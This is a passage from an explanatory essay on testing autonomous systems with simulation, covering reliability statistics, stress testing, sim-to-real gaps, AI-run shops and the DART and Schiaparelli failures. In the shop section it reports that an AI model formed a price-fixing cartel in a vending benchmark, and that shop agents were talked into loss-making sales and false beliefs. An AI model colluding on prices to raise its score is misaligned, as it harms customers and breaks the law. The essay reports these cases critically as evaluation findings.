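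A lot therefore depends on what justifies the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest verifying simple safety subsystems, looking at how similar systems turned out, and running clean simulations. But clean simulations can't account for hazards the simulator leaves out. To be 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, someone has to be at least 90% confident that those hazards cause fewer than about one death per 9 billion miles. Simulated miles can't show that, and it is hard to see what else could for a new design. Littlewood and Strigini had already made much the same objection. In their example, an assessor who has tested a system for a thousand hours and wants even odds that it will run for a million without failure must have been nearly that confident before testing began.

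A single death can also greatly weaken a favourable starting belief. With $\theta$ at 90%, showing that a car causes no more than about 4 deaths per billion miles takes roughly 190 million miles if there are no deaths, but 3.9 billion miles if there is one. In the least favourable case, a good car is practically perfect, so one death is strong evidence that this car is not a good one.

The Bayesian approach is more convincing for modest targets. For a farm or factory vehicle that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, Zhao and colleagues calculate that strong earlier evidence reduces the test to fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure, which a team can drive in a few weeks. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a meaningful number on software reliability in at least one kind of case, though probably not in all.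 The figures for airliners needn't deter someone who needs only a modest guarantee.

### Making failures appear sooner

Most simulated hours are uneventful, so engineers have developed ways of spending more of them on dangerous situations. Importance sampling does this while still producing an estimate of the failure rate. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close in one hour of driving out of 100,000, and the controller crashes in one such hour out of 100. The crash rate from cut-ins is then 1 in 10 million per hour. The method works like this:

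1. Engineers use traffic data to estimate how often dangerous cut-ins really happen.
2. They make the simulator produce one in every tenth hour, which is 10,000 times too often.
3. They run the controller and count its crashes.
4. They give each crash during a cut-in a weight of 1/10,000, to undo the exaggeration.
5. They add up the weighted crashes and divide by the number of simulated hours.

Ordinary simulation would need about a billion hours to produce a hundred crashes. With importance sampling, 100,000 hours would be enough, a speed-up of 10,000 times. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng and colleagues, 2023) reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. The researchers used driving data to train simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at the moments that mattered most, and ran a physical car on test tracks with virtual traffic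 around it.

The speed-up applies only to the hazards that the engineers chose to exaggerate. Suppose the 100,000 hours produce no crashes. The 10,000 hours with cut-ins then put an upper bound of 3 in a billion per hour on crashes from cut-ins. The other 90,000 hours are ordinary driving, and they give a much weaker bound of 1 in 30,000 per hour for every other hazard. The weights are also only as accurate as the traffic data they are based on.

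Adaptive stress testing searches for failures and doesn't try to estimate their rate. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed it to test collision-avoidance software for aircraft. For a driverless car, the search goes roughly as follows:

1. Engineers list the things that may vary, such as sensor noise and the movements of a pedestrian, and estimate how likely each variation is.
2. A search program picks a variation for each moment of a simulated run.
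3. The run earns a high score if the controller crashes and a smaller one if it nearly does. Unlikely variations reduce the score.
4. The search program learns from the scores and tries again, thousands of times.
5. Engineers examine the likeliest crashes that it has found.

A crash caused by a slight stumble and a little sensor noise deserves more attention than one that requires a pedestrian to sprint backwards. A search that finds no crashes doesn't give a failure rate, and the rule of three doesn't apply, because the search program did not pick its runs at random. It may have missed the conditions that cause crashes.

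Both methods are affected by the simulator's model error. The cruise-control simulator leaves out the engine delay, and changing the hills or wind can't add it, so importance sampling would give a faster estimate of the failure rate of a car whose engine responds instantly. A search may also turn up false alarms. Engineers can rule these out by checking the reported crashes on the physical machine, but those checks won't reveal crashes that the simulator missed.

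### What survives a software update

Suppose a team has ten million clean hours on version 41 of its controller, and version 42 changes one line to fix a bug. Littlewood and Strigini reject the assumption that a bug fix can only improve safety-critical software, because there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. They cite evidence that some large programs eventually reach a point where a fix is as likely to make things worse as better. The team therefore can't assume that the old hours still count for version 42.

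The simplest way to replace simulated hours is to run them again. Ten thousand simulations running in parallel at normal speed would repeat the ten million hours in about six weeks. Physical hours are much harder to replace, so a team will want to carry over as many of them as it can.

One good argument for counting version 41's physical runs as evidence for version 42 is that the new version would have behaved in the same way. To check this, the team feeds the recorded sensor data from those runs to version 42 and compares its commands with those that version 41 gave. As long as every command is the same and arrives at the same time, the machine would have moved in the same way and its sensors would have registered the same things, so that part of the run counts for version 42 too. The argument holds only until the first different command, because the rest of the recording comes from a path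 that version 42 might not have taken. The situations in which the versions differ need fresh tests, and they are often the ones the update was meant to change.

A second argument is that the change cannot affect a particular piece of evidence. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) proposes labelling each piece of evidence with the versions of everything used to produce it, so that a computer can find what is out of date. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) gives a formal procedure for deciding whether evidence about an old system is still enough for the new one. The argument works best when a system consists of separate parts. If a single neural network steers, brakes and reads the road signs, retraining it changes something that nearly all of the evidence depends on.

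When neither argument is strong enough, the team can still claim that the new version is probably no worse, and Zhao and colleagues give a formula for this too. Suppose version 41 has driven 300 million miles without a death, and the team was 90% confident beforehand that it was a hundred times safer than a human driver. To show with 95% confidence that version 42 is at least as safe as a human, the team needs no new miles if it is 99% sure that the update did no harm, about 20 million if it is 95% sure, and about 87 million if it is 90% sure. In the worst case, version 41 was almost perfect and the update spoiled it, and extra miles on version 41 cannot rule that out.

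In practice, people often negotiate whether a changed system needs new evidence. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), based on interviews with people who certify software, found that vendors and evaluators argue over how large a change is, and reuse as much evidence as possible after minor ones. It also describes a rule for security products under which a certified product did not need recertification if it contained a vulnerable version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The certificate stayed valid even though the vulnerability had weakened the evidence behind it.

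Changes outside the program code can also affect what a record proves. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, argue that only physical systems fail, not software on its own, so a record applies to the software together with the computer it runs on. Before anyone relies on the record, a team should therefore write down which software, settings, computer and operating domain it covers. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends something similar for AI services, and adds that a reliability claim should name the changes that trigger a reassessment. For a driverless car, those changes might include a new camera, a retrained network or a first winter with snow.

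## How to find where the simulated and physical systems differ

It can take millions of physical hours to bound the part of the failure rate that a simulator misses. Looking for its causes is much quicker, because engineers can compare the simulator with the machine one part at a time. A sensible order is:

1. Sensors: put the real sensors in front of known objects and compare their readings with the simulated ones.
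2. Actuators: send identical commands to the physical and simulated machines and compare how they move.
3. Timing: measure the delay between an event in front of a sensor and the machine's response.
4. Surroundings: visit the site, list the conditions there and check whether the simulator includes them.
5. People and other machines: compare their reactions to the controller with those of their simulated counterparts.

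The list starts with parts that engineers can test on a bench and ends with things they can only observe in use. Working in this order also helps separate the causes. If a physical car stops closer to a pedestrian than the simulated one did, engineers who have already compared the brakes know whether to suspect the brakes or the simulated pedestrian.

The sensor and actuator checks are best done with the controller disconnected. In a closed loop, the simulated and physical machines soon reach different positions, and from then on their sensor readings and commands all differ at once.

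### Sensors

A simulated camera calculates each pixel from the modelled shapes, materials and lights, while a real camera adds lens distortion, motion blur, electrical noise and dirt. LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, gets weak reflections from dark surfaces and false ones from spray. Some simulators omit these effects and give the controller an exact list of nearby objects, so it is never tested on late or missed detections.

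Lambertenghi and colleagues measured such differences on the small model car they tested in Munich in 2025. They placed obstacles 40 to 160 centimetres in front of it and compared simulated sensor data with real data from the same positions. On a standard scale of image similarity, where identical images score 1, the simulated camera images scored 0.21. The simulated depth readings were off by 11 centimetres on average, and the worst reading in a scan was typically off by about a metre.

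You can't tell from these figures whether the controller would act differently. A simulated floor in the wrong shade of grey may do no harm, but one missing reflection from a chair leg can cause the software to miss an obstacle. It is more useful to run the perception software on both sets of data and compare which objects it detects, where it places them and how early it finds them.

The comparison should include bad conditions as well as clean laboratory ones. Three of the 235 studies in Lambertenghi and colleagues' October 2026 mapping used chambers with artificial rain, fog or spray. A team without a chamber can still test some bad conditions, for example by smearing mud on a lens cover.

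### Actuators and wear

In a simple simulator, a motor does exactly what the controller commands, but a physical motor has friction, play in its gears and perhaps a battery that is running down. The Munich model car didn't move until the throttle reached about a third of its maximum.

To compare the physical car with the simulated one, Lambertenghi and colleagues recorded the commands from physical runs and replayed them to the simulated car with the same timing. At constant throttle, the physical car covered 2.87 metres in three seconds and the simulated one went 30% further. (The paper also gives the simulated car a lower average speed, which is hard to square with a longer distance in the same time.)

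Averaged over three steering settings, the physical car turned left with a radius of 1.79 metres and right with a radius of 1.14 metres. The simulated radius was 0.81 metres too small for left turns and 0.16 metres too small for right turns. Subtracting these errors gives a simulated radius of 0.98 metres in both directions, so the simulation didn't reproduce the physical car's asymmetry. The researchers suspect that the simulated car had been calibrated on right turns. A team that tested only right turns would have found a difference too small to be statistically significant, and might have stopped testing.

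The error disappeared in the vehicle-in-the-loop runs, as one would expect, because the physical car did the turning and was in effect being compared with itself.

Wear makes the problem worse over time because the simulator doesn't change with the machine. A three-year simulation may treat the brakes as new every day. Feedback can also hide wear in the physical machine. Suppose a worn pump delivers 8% less water than a new one at the same setting. The controller raises the setting from 70% to 76%, so the tank's water level stays normal. The problem appears when the plant needs full flow and the pump can't supply it.

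Engineers should therefore compare the commands as well as the results, and repeat the tests on the oldest machine available. They should also measure the pump instead of relying on its data sheet, because the controller's designers may have used the same data sheet. Any error in it would then be in both the controller and the simulator, and such shared errors have destroyed spacecraft.

### Timing and feedback

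Delays are easy to leave out of a simulation because many simulators can stop the simulated clock while the controller computes, but a physical car keeps moving during that time. Its camera might take 50 milliseconds to deliver an image, the computer 60 to process it, the network 20 to pass on the command and the steering 70 to respond. Each delay is small, but they add up to 0.2 seconds.

Steering with such a delay follows the same kind of equation as the delayed cruise control, and a short calculation shows where the limit on the delay comes from. Let $x$ be the car's distance from the middle of its lane. The controller moves the car back at a speed of $k$ times this distance, but it acts on a value from a time $T$ earlier:

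$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,x(t-T).$$

In a simulator without the delay, a controller with $k$ equal to 10 per second removes 99% of any error within half a second. To find the longest delay that the loop can tolerate, we can look for a swing that neither grows nor dies away, such as $x = \cos\omega t$. Putting this into the equation gives

$$\omega \sin\omega t = k\cos(\omega t - \omega T).$$

A sine wave is a cosine wave that runs a quarter of a cycle late, so $\sin\omega t = \cos(\omega t - \pi/2)$. The two sides therefore match when $\omega = k$ and $\omega T = \pi/2$, which means that

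$$kT = \frac{\pi}{2} \approx 1.57.$$

The loop is stable without a delay, and the shortest delay that allows a sustained oscillation is the one at which $kT = \pi/2$. Errors therefore die away when $kT$ is below $\pi/2$ and grow when it is above.

When $k$ is 10, the limit is 0.157 seconds. On hardware with a 0.2-second delay, $kT$ is 2. The car then swings from side to side every three-quarters of a second, and each swing is nearly twice as wide as the one before. A swing of 1 centimetre grows to about 75 centimetres in five seconds.

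Reducing $k$ to 5 would lower $kT$ to 1 and make the physical car stable, though the car would correct its errors more slowly. But engineers who see only the simulation have no reason to reduce $k$. They may even raise it, since the simulated car then returns to its lane sooner.

Feedback can also magnify a small difference even when the control loop is stable. Suppose a box is almost exactly in the middle of the car's path, and the controller steers around it on the side with more room. If the simulated sensors place the box 2 centimetres too far to the left, the simulated car may pass on the right and the physical car on the left. Two seconds later, the cars are a metre apart and facing different obstacles.

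Engineers can measure the whole delay from camera to brakes by loading a test program that brakes when it detects a light, then flashing a light at the camera and timing the first movement of the brakes. The test is worth repeating thousands of times with the computer hot and busy, because the average can hide an occasional very late command.

Lambertenghi and colleagues timed their set-up over 5,000 samples. The end-to-end driving software took about 15 milliseconds and the modular software about 20, and commands reached the car every 50.5 milliseconds. These timings varied little between experiments, so differences in command timing probably don't explain their results, but the study also can't show how much damage an unmodelled delay would do. Published research offers little help, because only two of the 179 studies in their mapping that tried to reduce the reality gap modelled the computer's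 timing.

### Surroundings

A simulated warehouse might have the right shelves and aisles but lack the low winter sun that shines through the loading door at four o'clock, or the slippery floor on Fridays after the cleaners have polished it. The people who work there could describe both of these ordinary conditions in a few minutes, but engineers who have only seen the floor plan will probably miss them.

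For each condition on the list, engineers should ask whether it affects the sensors, the tyres or, like standing water, both.

Logs from physical runs are another good source, because they contain conditions nobody thought to list. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) describes Surrealist, a program that starts from the path and sensor readings of a real drone flight. It searches for a simulated test that reproduces the flight, then alters that test to find more dangerous ones. The robot maker ANYbotics tried the method for six months on its four-legged robot, ANYmal. The generated tests exposed faults that manual tests had missed, and the company adopted them as a check before each release.

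A simulated flight can match the real one even when the simulation contains errors, though. If the search can move the obstacles, a box 10 centimetres out of place may cancel out an error in the model of the drone's motion. Engineers can guard against this by keeping everything they have measured at the site at its measured value throughout the search. If no simulated flight then matches the real one, they should check the model of the drone.

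### One car in four kinds of test

Lambertenghi and colleagues let their car drive itself to see which differences change the outcome of a test, because comparing the simulated and physical systems part by part doesn't show this. Of the study's 311 test executions, 126 were driving runs, 95 compared the car's movements and 90 compared its sensor data.

The researchers used two driving systems. The end-to-end system was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. It was trained on nearly 180,000 images from 50 laps of physical driving, including mirrored copies. The modular system used depth readings instead. One part grouped the readings into obstacles, another planned a path around them, and a third followed the path.

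In the easy scenario, two obstacles stood on straight sections shortly after bends, where the car had plenty of time to react. In the hard scenario, one stood on a bend and the other just beyond it. The third scenario took place in a new room, with a different floor, narrower lane markings and a more cluttered background. The table shows how many runs ended with the car hitting an obstacle or leaving its lane.

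| Scenario and driving system | Physical | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Hard, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| New room, modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |
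| New room, end-to-end | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

In the hard scenario, a team that relied on software-in-the-loop tests would have chosen the wrong system. The modular system passed every simulated run and failed half of the physical ones, while the end-to-end system failed every simulated run and passed every physical one.

In the new room, the end-to-end system passed all three simulated runs and failed all three physical ones. The same software had produced false alarms in the other room, so the team couldn't have fixed the mismatch by assuming that simulation is always too harsh on the end-to-end system.

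The researchers trace both errors to the images. The network had learned from real images of the first room, and the simulated ones looked very different. They think the simulated images of the new room lacked whatever made the network perform poorly on the real ones. This explanation seems plausible but incomplete, because the network also handled simulated images in the easy scenario.

They had better evidence for the cause of the modular system's failures. Its design let them bypass the perception software and give the planner the obstacles' true positions. They did this in eight physical and eight simulated runs of the hard scenario, and the car completed all 16. If it still had an even chance of failing each physical run, the probability of completing all eight would be 1 in 256. The gap between the simulated and physical paths also shrank from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. The failures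 therefore came from perception. The depth sensor had detected the obstacles too late, and the simulation had not shown this because its sensor gave ideal readings.

Other teams can use this kind of test if their controller has separate parts. They replace one part's output with the true values, run the scenario again and see whether the failures go away. Failures are harder to trace when the controller is a single neural network, because it has no separate parts whose output can be replaced.

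The vehicle-in-the-loop results also point to perception. When the physical car drove using simulated sensor data, the end-to-end system still failed every run of the hard scenario. The modular system failed two of eight runs, but it hit a different obstacle and left the lane in a different place than in the physical runs.

Mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as physical tests in every scenario. In the hard scenario, the modular system hit the same obstacle in both, although it left the lane at slightly different points. The end-to-end system's mixed-reality path was 0.30 metres from its physical path, compared with 3.25 metres in software-in-the-loop tests.

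Mixed reality did so well partly because it left little to simulate. It still required the physical car and the room, which allowed far fewer tests than pure simulation. The virtual objects also weren't always in the right place. With two obstacles 40 centimetres away, the outlines of the virtual and real objects shared 75% of their combined area, but at 160 centimetres they shared only 29%.

The samples were small. The researchers repeated each physical test in the first room at least five times and continued until they had four successes, so the modular system had eight runs in the hard scenario. Even if those runs were independent, no failures in eight simulated runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence. If the physical and simulated failure rates were equal, all four failures would occur in the physical runs about 4% of the time. The corresponding chance is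 1 in 252 for the end-to-end result in the hard scenario, which is much stronger evidence of a difference, and 1 in 20 for the new-room result. Useful agreement statistics would require many more matched runs.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to full-size cars. A model car on two indoor tracks doesn't reproduce a real car's suspension or weight distribution, and the simulator's images weren't fully realistic. The researchers say these limits may have exaggerated the gap, especially for perception, but they expect similar problems, to a different degree, with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators. That seems reasonable. The study shows that simulation can rank two systems wrongly, but it doesn't measure how often this happens for road cars.

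### What researchers measure

The Munich study is unusual in comparing sensor data, vehicle motion and driving results on the same car. In their mapping, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that most research concentrates on a few parts of the problem. Of the 235 studies, 109 dealt with the realism of scenarios and other road users, and 105 with perception. Another 62 examined how the automated car itself behaves, including 37 on its dynamics and actuators. Only seven dealt with how the car estimates its own position, and three with communications. (Some studies count in more than one group.)

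The researchers also sorted the measurements into families. The numbers below overlap as well.

| What the study compared | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception results | 107 |
| Driving behaviour or the car's path | 96 |
| Vehicle motion, such as acceleration or steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies used measurements from at least two of these families, nine used at least three, and three used all four. This is a weak basis for claims about safety, because better agreement in one family may not improve agreement in another. A team can make its simulated images look much more realistic without changing how the car drives, but a timing error of a few milliseconds can turn a pass into a failure if the car was barely stopping in time.

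Even the three studies that used all four families may not have connected them. Connecting them requires showing that a difference in the sensor data changed the car's behaviour, and that this change altered the test result. The mapping couldn't establish how many studies did this. It covers only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so companies may have better unpublished evidence.

### Traffic that doesn't react

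None of the obstacles in the Munich study moved. Real traffic does, and it also responds to what the controller does.

In the mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 63 studies used recorded or replayed test cases. Replaying recorded traffic is an easy way to include realistic movements, but the replayed road users can't react when the controller does something the original driver didn't. Suppose the driver in the recording stopped at a crossing, with another car close behind. If the controller stops 10 metres earlier, the car behind continues along its recorded path and hits the controlled car. That is probably a false alarm, since a real driver would have seen the brake lights.

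Replay can also hide a failure. Suppose the original driver waited at a junction until an approaching motorist slowed down to let her in. The controller pulls out more abruptly, but the recorded motorist slows down as before, so the controller passes the test even though another motorist might have sped up.

A replayed run is therefore most reliable while the controller's actions stay close to the original driver's. Engineers should record when they diverge, and treat any later collision or near miss as a reason to run a reactive test.

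Reactive tests use simulated road users that respond to the controller. Some follow fixed rules, such as keeping two seconds behind the car in front, and others imitate drivers in traffic recordings. These tests are better than replaying recorded traffic, but the recordings mostly show people reacting to human drivers. Pedestrians may behave differently once they learn that a driverless car always stops for them. The best check is to compare the simulation with recordings of how people respond to the real controller, but these can only be made once the controller is in use around people.

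### A simulated shop and real ones

Shops run by AI offer an unusual chance to compare simulated people with real ones. The AI agent is a kind of central controller, because it reads the stock levels, sales figures and messages, then decides what to buy, what to charge and what to tell people. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, has created a simulated shop and several real ones.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It starts with $500, finds suppliers, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. Sales depend on factors such as season, weather and price. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. In late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

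A real version of the shop opened in 2025 at the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked the AI into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss. Newer models, better tools and required checks on prices and delivery times later eliminated most of the weeks with losses. People still had to stock the shelves and step in when the AI got into awkward situations with customers.

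Those situations show behaviour that a simulated customer can lack. One employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions months in advance, and the AI was ready to agree until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Another employee persuaded it that a colleague had been elected chief executive. When *Wall Street Journal* reporters took over a machine with a starting balance of $1,000, the AI bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

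Anthropic's employees and the reporters were trying to find weaknesses, so they were probably harder on the AI than ordinary customers would be. Anthropic also noticed that its staff tried to trick the AI less often as the novelty wore off, which could make a shop look more robust than it was. The company concluded that simulations "only get you so far."

Andon Labs added some of the problems it had met with its real machines to the second version of the simulation, including dishonest suppliers and costly refunds. This is a sensible way to improve a simulator, but it mainly adds problems someone has already met.

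In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 to run a store in San Francisco. After five months, just over $60,000 was left and the store had taken in about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The AI itself had also cost about $20,000. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

Luna also had to manage people, which the simulated vending machine doesn't require. It failed to schedule anyone for opening day, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after losing track of its own attendance policy. Andon Labs had to prompt Luna to look for the policy, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem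 at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which an AI called Mona runs, was still losing money in November 2026. It made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and on many days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026), a second-hand account that needs confirmation, reports one possible reason: Mona stopped ordering pastries to avoid waste, and customers who came in for food left and said they wouldn't return. A simulation in which sales depended only on the weather, the day and the price would miss this, because its customers would still come back the next morning.

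These losses don't prove that the simulation is wrong. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) puts the store's rent at $7,500 a month. A vending machine that costs $2 a day is a much easier business than a store with that rent and two employees. A human manager might have lost money there too, and the founders told reporters that they didn't expect the store to be lucrative. The models also differed. Luna started on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was using Claude Fable 5 by July, and neither was one of the two leading models in the simulation.

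The kinds of mistakes an AI makes are better evidence of these differences than its profits. In the simulation, the score is the bank balance at the end of the year. Futurism reports that in a competitive version, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel with rival machines and raised the price of bottled water to $3. Price-fixing is illegal in the United States, so a real shop that did the same could end up in court. According to etailment, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson has said that more ruthless models made more money in tests, but a real shop has employees who can quit.

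For a fairer comparison, Andon Labs could run the same model in both places and give the simulation the café's menu, costs and opening hours. If the simulated café then sold 60 coffees a day, the researchers would know that the simulated customers were unrealistic before they looked at the AI's decisions.

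## How to find mistakes shared by the controller and its simulator

Comparing a simulated part with the physical one works well once somebody suspects a difference. Engineers are less likely to suspect a mistake shared by the controller and the simulator, because their behaviour matches and every run looks fine.

Consider a driverless car that waits as long as it can before a stop line and then brakes at full force. From a speed $v$, with a deceleration $a$, it needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. The controller's designers took a deceleration $a_c$ from the tyre maker's data sheet, so the controller starts braking $v^2/2a_c$ before the line. The car then overshoots the line by

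$$x = \frac{v^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a}-\frac{1}{a_c}\right).$$

If the simulator's builders used the same data sheet, $a$ equals $a_c$ and the simulated overshoot is zero at every speed, however many times the simulation is run. Suppose the data sheet gives a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, but the tyres provide only 6 on a real road. At 20 metres per second, the physical car stops 8.3 metres past the line.

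A simulator with a different wrong value, such as 7, would have shown an overshoot of 3.6 metres. The engineers would then have had to find out why the two figures differed, and would probably have measured the tyres. A simulated run only checks the controller's assumptions against the simulator's, so checking either set against the real world requires a physical measurement.

Some of the best-documented examples come from spacecraft, because engineers can't rehearse a whole Mars landing on Earth and space agencies investigate their failures in detail. These cases show how shared assumptions cause accidents, but not how often, because successful landings are rarely investigated.

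### The DART collision

In April 2005 NASA launched DART, a spacecraft that was supposed to find an old communications satellite and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. Less than 11 hours into the 24-hour mission, DART ran into the satellite. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* traces the collision to how the navigation software handled its GPS data.

The software kept a running estimate of DART's position and speed and compared it with measurements. A setting called the gain determined how much weight the software gave the measurements. If the estimate and the measurement differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and restarted from the main GPS receiver's values. That receiver's velocity reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second.

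A simplified calculation shows how a low gain can turn this small error into an endless series of resets. Let $b$ be the velocity error, $\Delta t$ the time between measurements and $D$ the gap between the estimated and measured positions. The gap grows by $b\,\Delta t$ between measurements, and each correction removes a share $K$ of it, where $K$ is the gain. Then

$$D_{\text{next}} = (1-K)\,D + b\,\Delta t,$$

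which settles at $D = b\,\Delta t/K$. With one measurement per second and a gain of 0.1, the gap levels off at 6 metres. With a gain of 0.01 it heads for 60 metres. If the software resets at 30 metres, the higher gain never causes a reset, but the lower one does so after 69 seconds, and the reset brings back the same wrong velocity.

These settings are invented, and a real navigation filter would also correct its velocity estimate. But DART got stuck in a similar cycle and reset about once every three minutes. The pre-flight simulations missed the problem because the simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly. When $b$ is zero, $D$ settles at zero for any gain, so a low gain looks harmless.

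The error got past the team in several steps:

1. Someone changed the reset logic so that it used the receiver's velocity reading. Most of the team didn't know about the change.
2. The people testing and modelling the receiver thought that nothing used this reading, so they neither corrected the error nor added it to the simulator. A software fix for the known bug existed, but the team never installed it.
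3. Engineers discovered that a simulation model lacked a conversion between units, after they had finished most of the hardware-in-the-loop tests.
4. Correcting that model led them to lower the gain, because simulations suggested that DART would then perform better near the satellite.
5. The launch was close, so they did not test the new gain properly with the flight hardware and software.

After the accident, investigators analysed the pre-flight test data and showed that the original, higher gain would have broken the cycle of resets. Under the written requirements, the navigation software should have tolerated velocity errors of up to 2 metres per second, but it failed with an error less than a third that size.

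In flight, the wrong navigation data made the thrusters fire far too often. Operators on the ground noticed the navigation problems and high fuel use but could not send DART commands. DART had to pass through an imaginary sphere 200 metres behind the satellite before it could start measuring its distance from the satellite with a more accurate sensor. The sphere had a radius of only 6.3 metres, and DART missed it by less than 2 metres.

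The sensor continued to supply the satellite's direction, so DART steered straight towards the satellite without an accurate measure of the distance to it. The collision-avoidance system came on 83 seconds before impact, but it relied on the same navigation data. When DART hit the satellite at 1.5 metres per second, its software calculated that the satellite was 130 metres away and that DART was backing away at 0.3 metres per second.

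The faulty simulation was only one of the causes. Scott Croomes, who led the investigation, said "there was not one single cause," according to SpaceNews (2006). He also said that export rules had made it hard for DART's builder, Orbital Sciences, to talk freely with the British supplier of the receiver. NASA lists schedule pressure, an inexperienced team, poor documentation, weak reviews and the project's origin as a cheap, risky experiment. Orbital Sciences had also reused rocket software that couldn't adapt to unexpected inputs in orbit.

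A realistic receiver model would probably have shown the resets before launch. The team might not have acted on them, though, since it had already left a known bug unfixed.

### The Schiaparelli crash

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent Schiaparelli to Mars in 2016 to practise landing there, but it crashed. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public report of the inquiry, describes a single end-to-end simulator as the only tool for verifying the whole landing in advance. The simulator combined models of the atmosphere, parachute, sensors and thrusters, and a serious mistake in any of them could invalidate the result.

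Engineers also had a test bench with real electronics, but like the simulator, it did not include the sideways movements and pulsing of a parachute as it inflates. The bench had a real inertial measurement unit, the sensor that measures how fast the lander rotates, but the engineers could not feed motion into it. They used it only to check electrical connections and whether signals had the right sign.

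When the parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, the lander swung back and forth about 2.5 times a second. It briefly rotated faster than the sensor could measure (saturation), and the sensor raised a warning flag. While the flag was up, the navigation software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate. The engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer.

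The resulting error is roughly the assumed rate multiplied by how long the flag lasts. For example, if the maximum rate were 150 degrees per second, a flag lasting 15 milliseconds would add about 2 degrees of error, and one lasting 1.1 seconds would add 165. The software's actual error was about 165 degrees, so it calculated that the lander was almost upside down. But the swinging had soon died away, and the lander was hanging almost straight below its parachute.

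The radar then measured the distance to the ground correctly. To turn that distance into an altitude, the software used the angle between the radar beam and the vertical. For a single beam, the calculation is

$$h = R\cos\phi,$$

where $R$ is the measured distance and $\phi$ the estimated angle. With the beam pointing straight down from 3.7 kilometres, $\phi$ should have been zero and $h$ 3.7 kilometres. But the cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, which gives an altitude of −3.6 kilometres, far below the surface of Mars.

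The software detected that the radar and the motion data disagreed. Its designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from a faulty radar, so the software did not check the lander's estimated orientation. The lander couldn't land without the radar, so after five seconds the software used it anyway and combined the correct distance with the wrong angle.

Since the calculated altitude was below the limit for releasing the parachute, the software released it. The thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of the planned 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The software switched them off when the lander's energy fell below a threshold. Per kilogram, that energy is

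$$E = gh + \frac{v^2}{2},$$

where $g$ is about 3.7 metres per second squared on Mars. With $h$ at −3.6 kilometres, the lander would have had to travel at more than 160 metres per second to have a positive energy. It fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 150 metres per second, or 540 kilometres an hour.

### Why nobody expected the swinging

The investigators first checked whether the sensor had malfunctioned. It worked normally in further tests, and they could reconstruct the same rotation from the lander's accelerometers, so the swinging had been real.

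They concluded that the pulsing of the parachute's area, which the simulator left out, could alone explain the fast rotation. The simulator also made the parachute's position at the start of inflation depend on the lander's orientation when the parachute was fired. NASA's experience contradicted that, and wind-tunnel tests for earlier NASA missions had shown that such violent motion should be expected. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) ran its own, more detailed model after the crash, a significant number of runs exceeded the sensor's limit.

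The team's engineers had run Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer draws uncertain conditions such as the wind at random for each run. Tolker-Nielsen reports that these runs had already shown that the lander could rotate faster than 150 degrees per second. The team didn't combine the worst conditions around that case to see how much faster it might turn. Because they expected the sensor to stay within its range, they didn't plan for what would happen if it didn't.

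More physical testing would not necessarily have exposed the problem. The project had cancelled a high-altitude parachute drop, but that test would have taken place below the speed of sound. The dangerous parachute forces grow rapidly above about 1.4 times the speed of sound, so the drop would have missed them too. The team might have taken a successful drop as evidence that the model was right.

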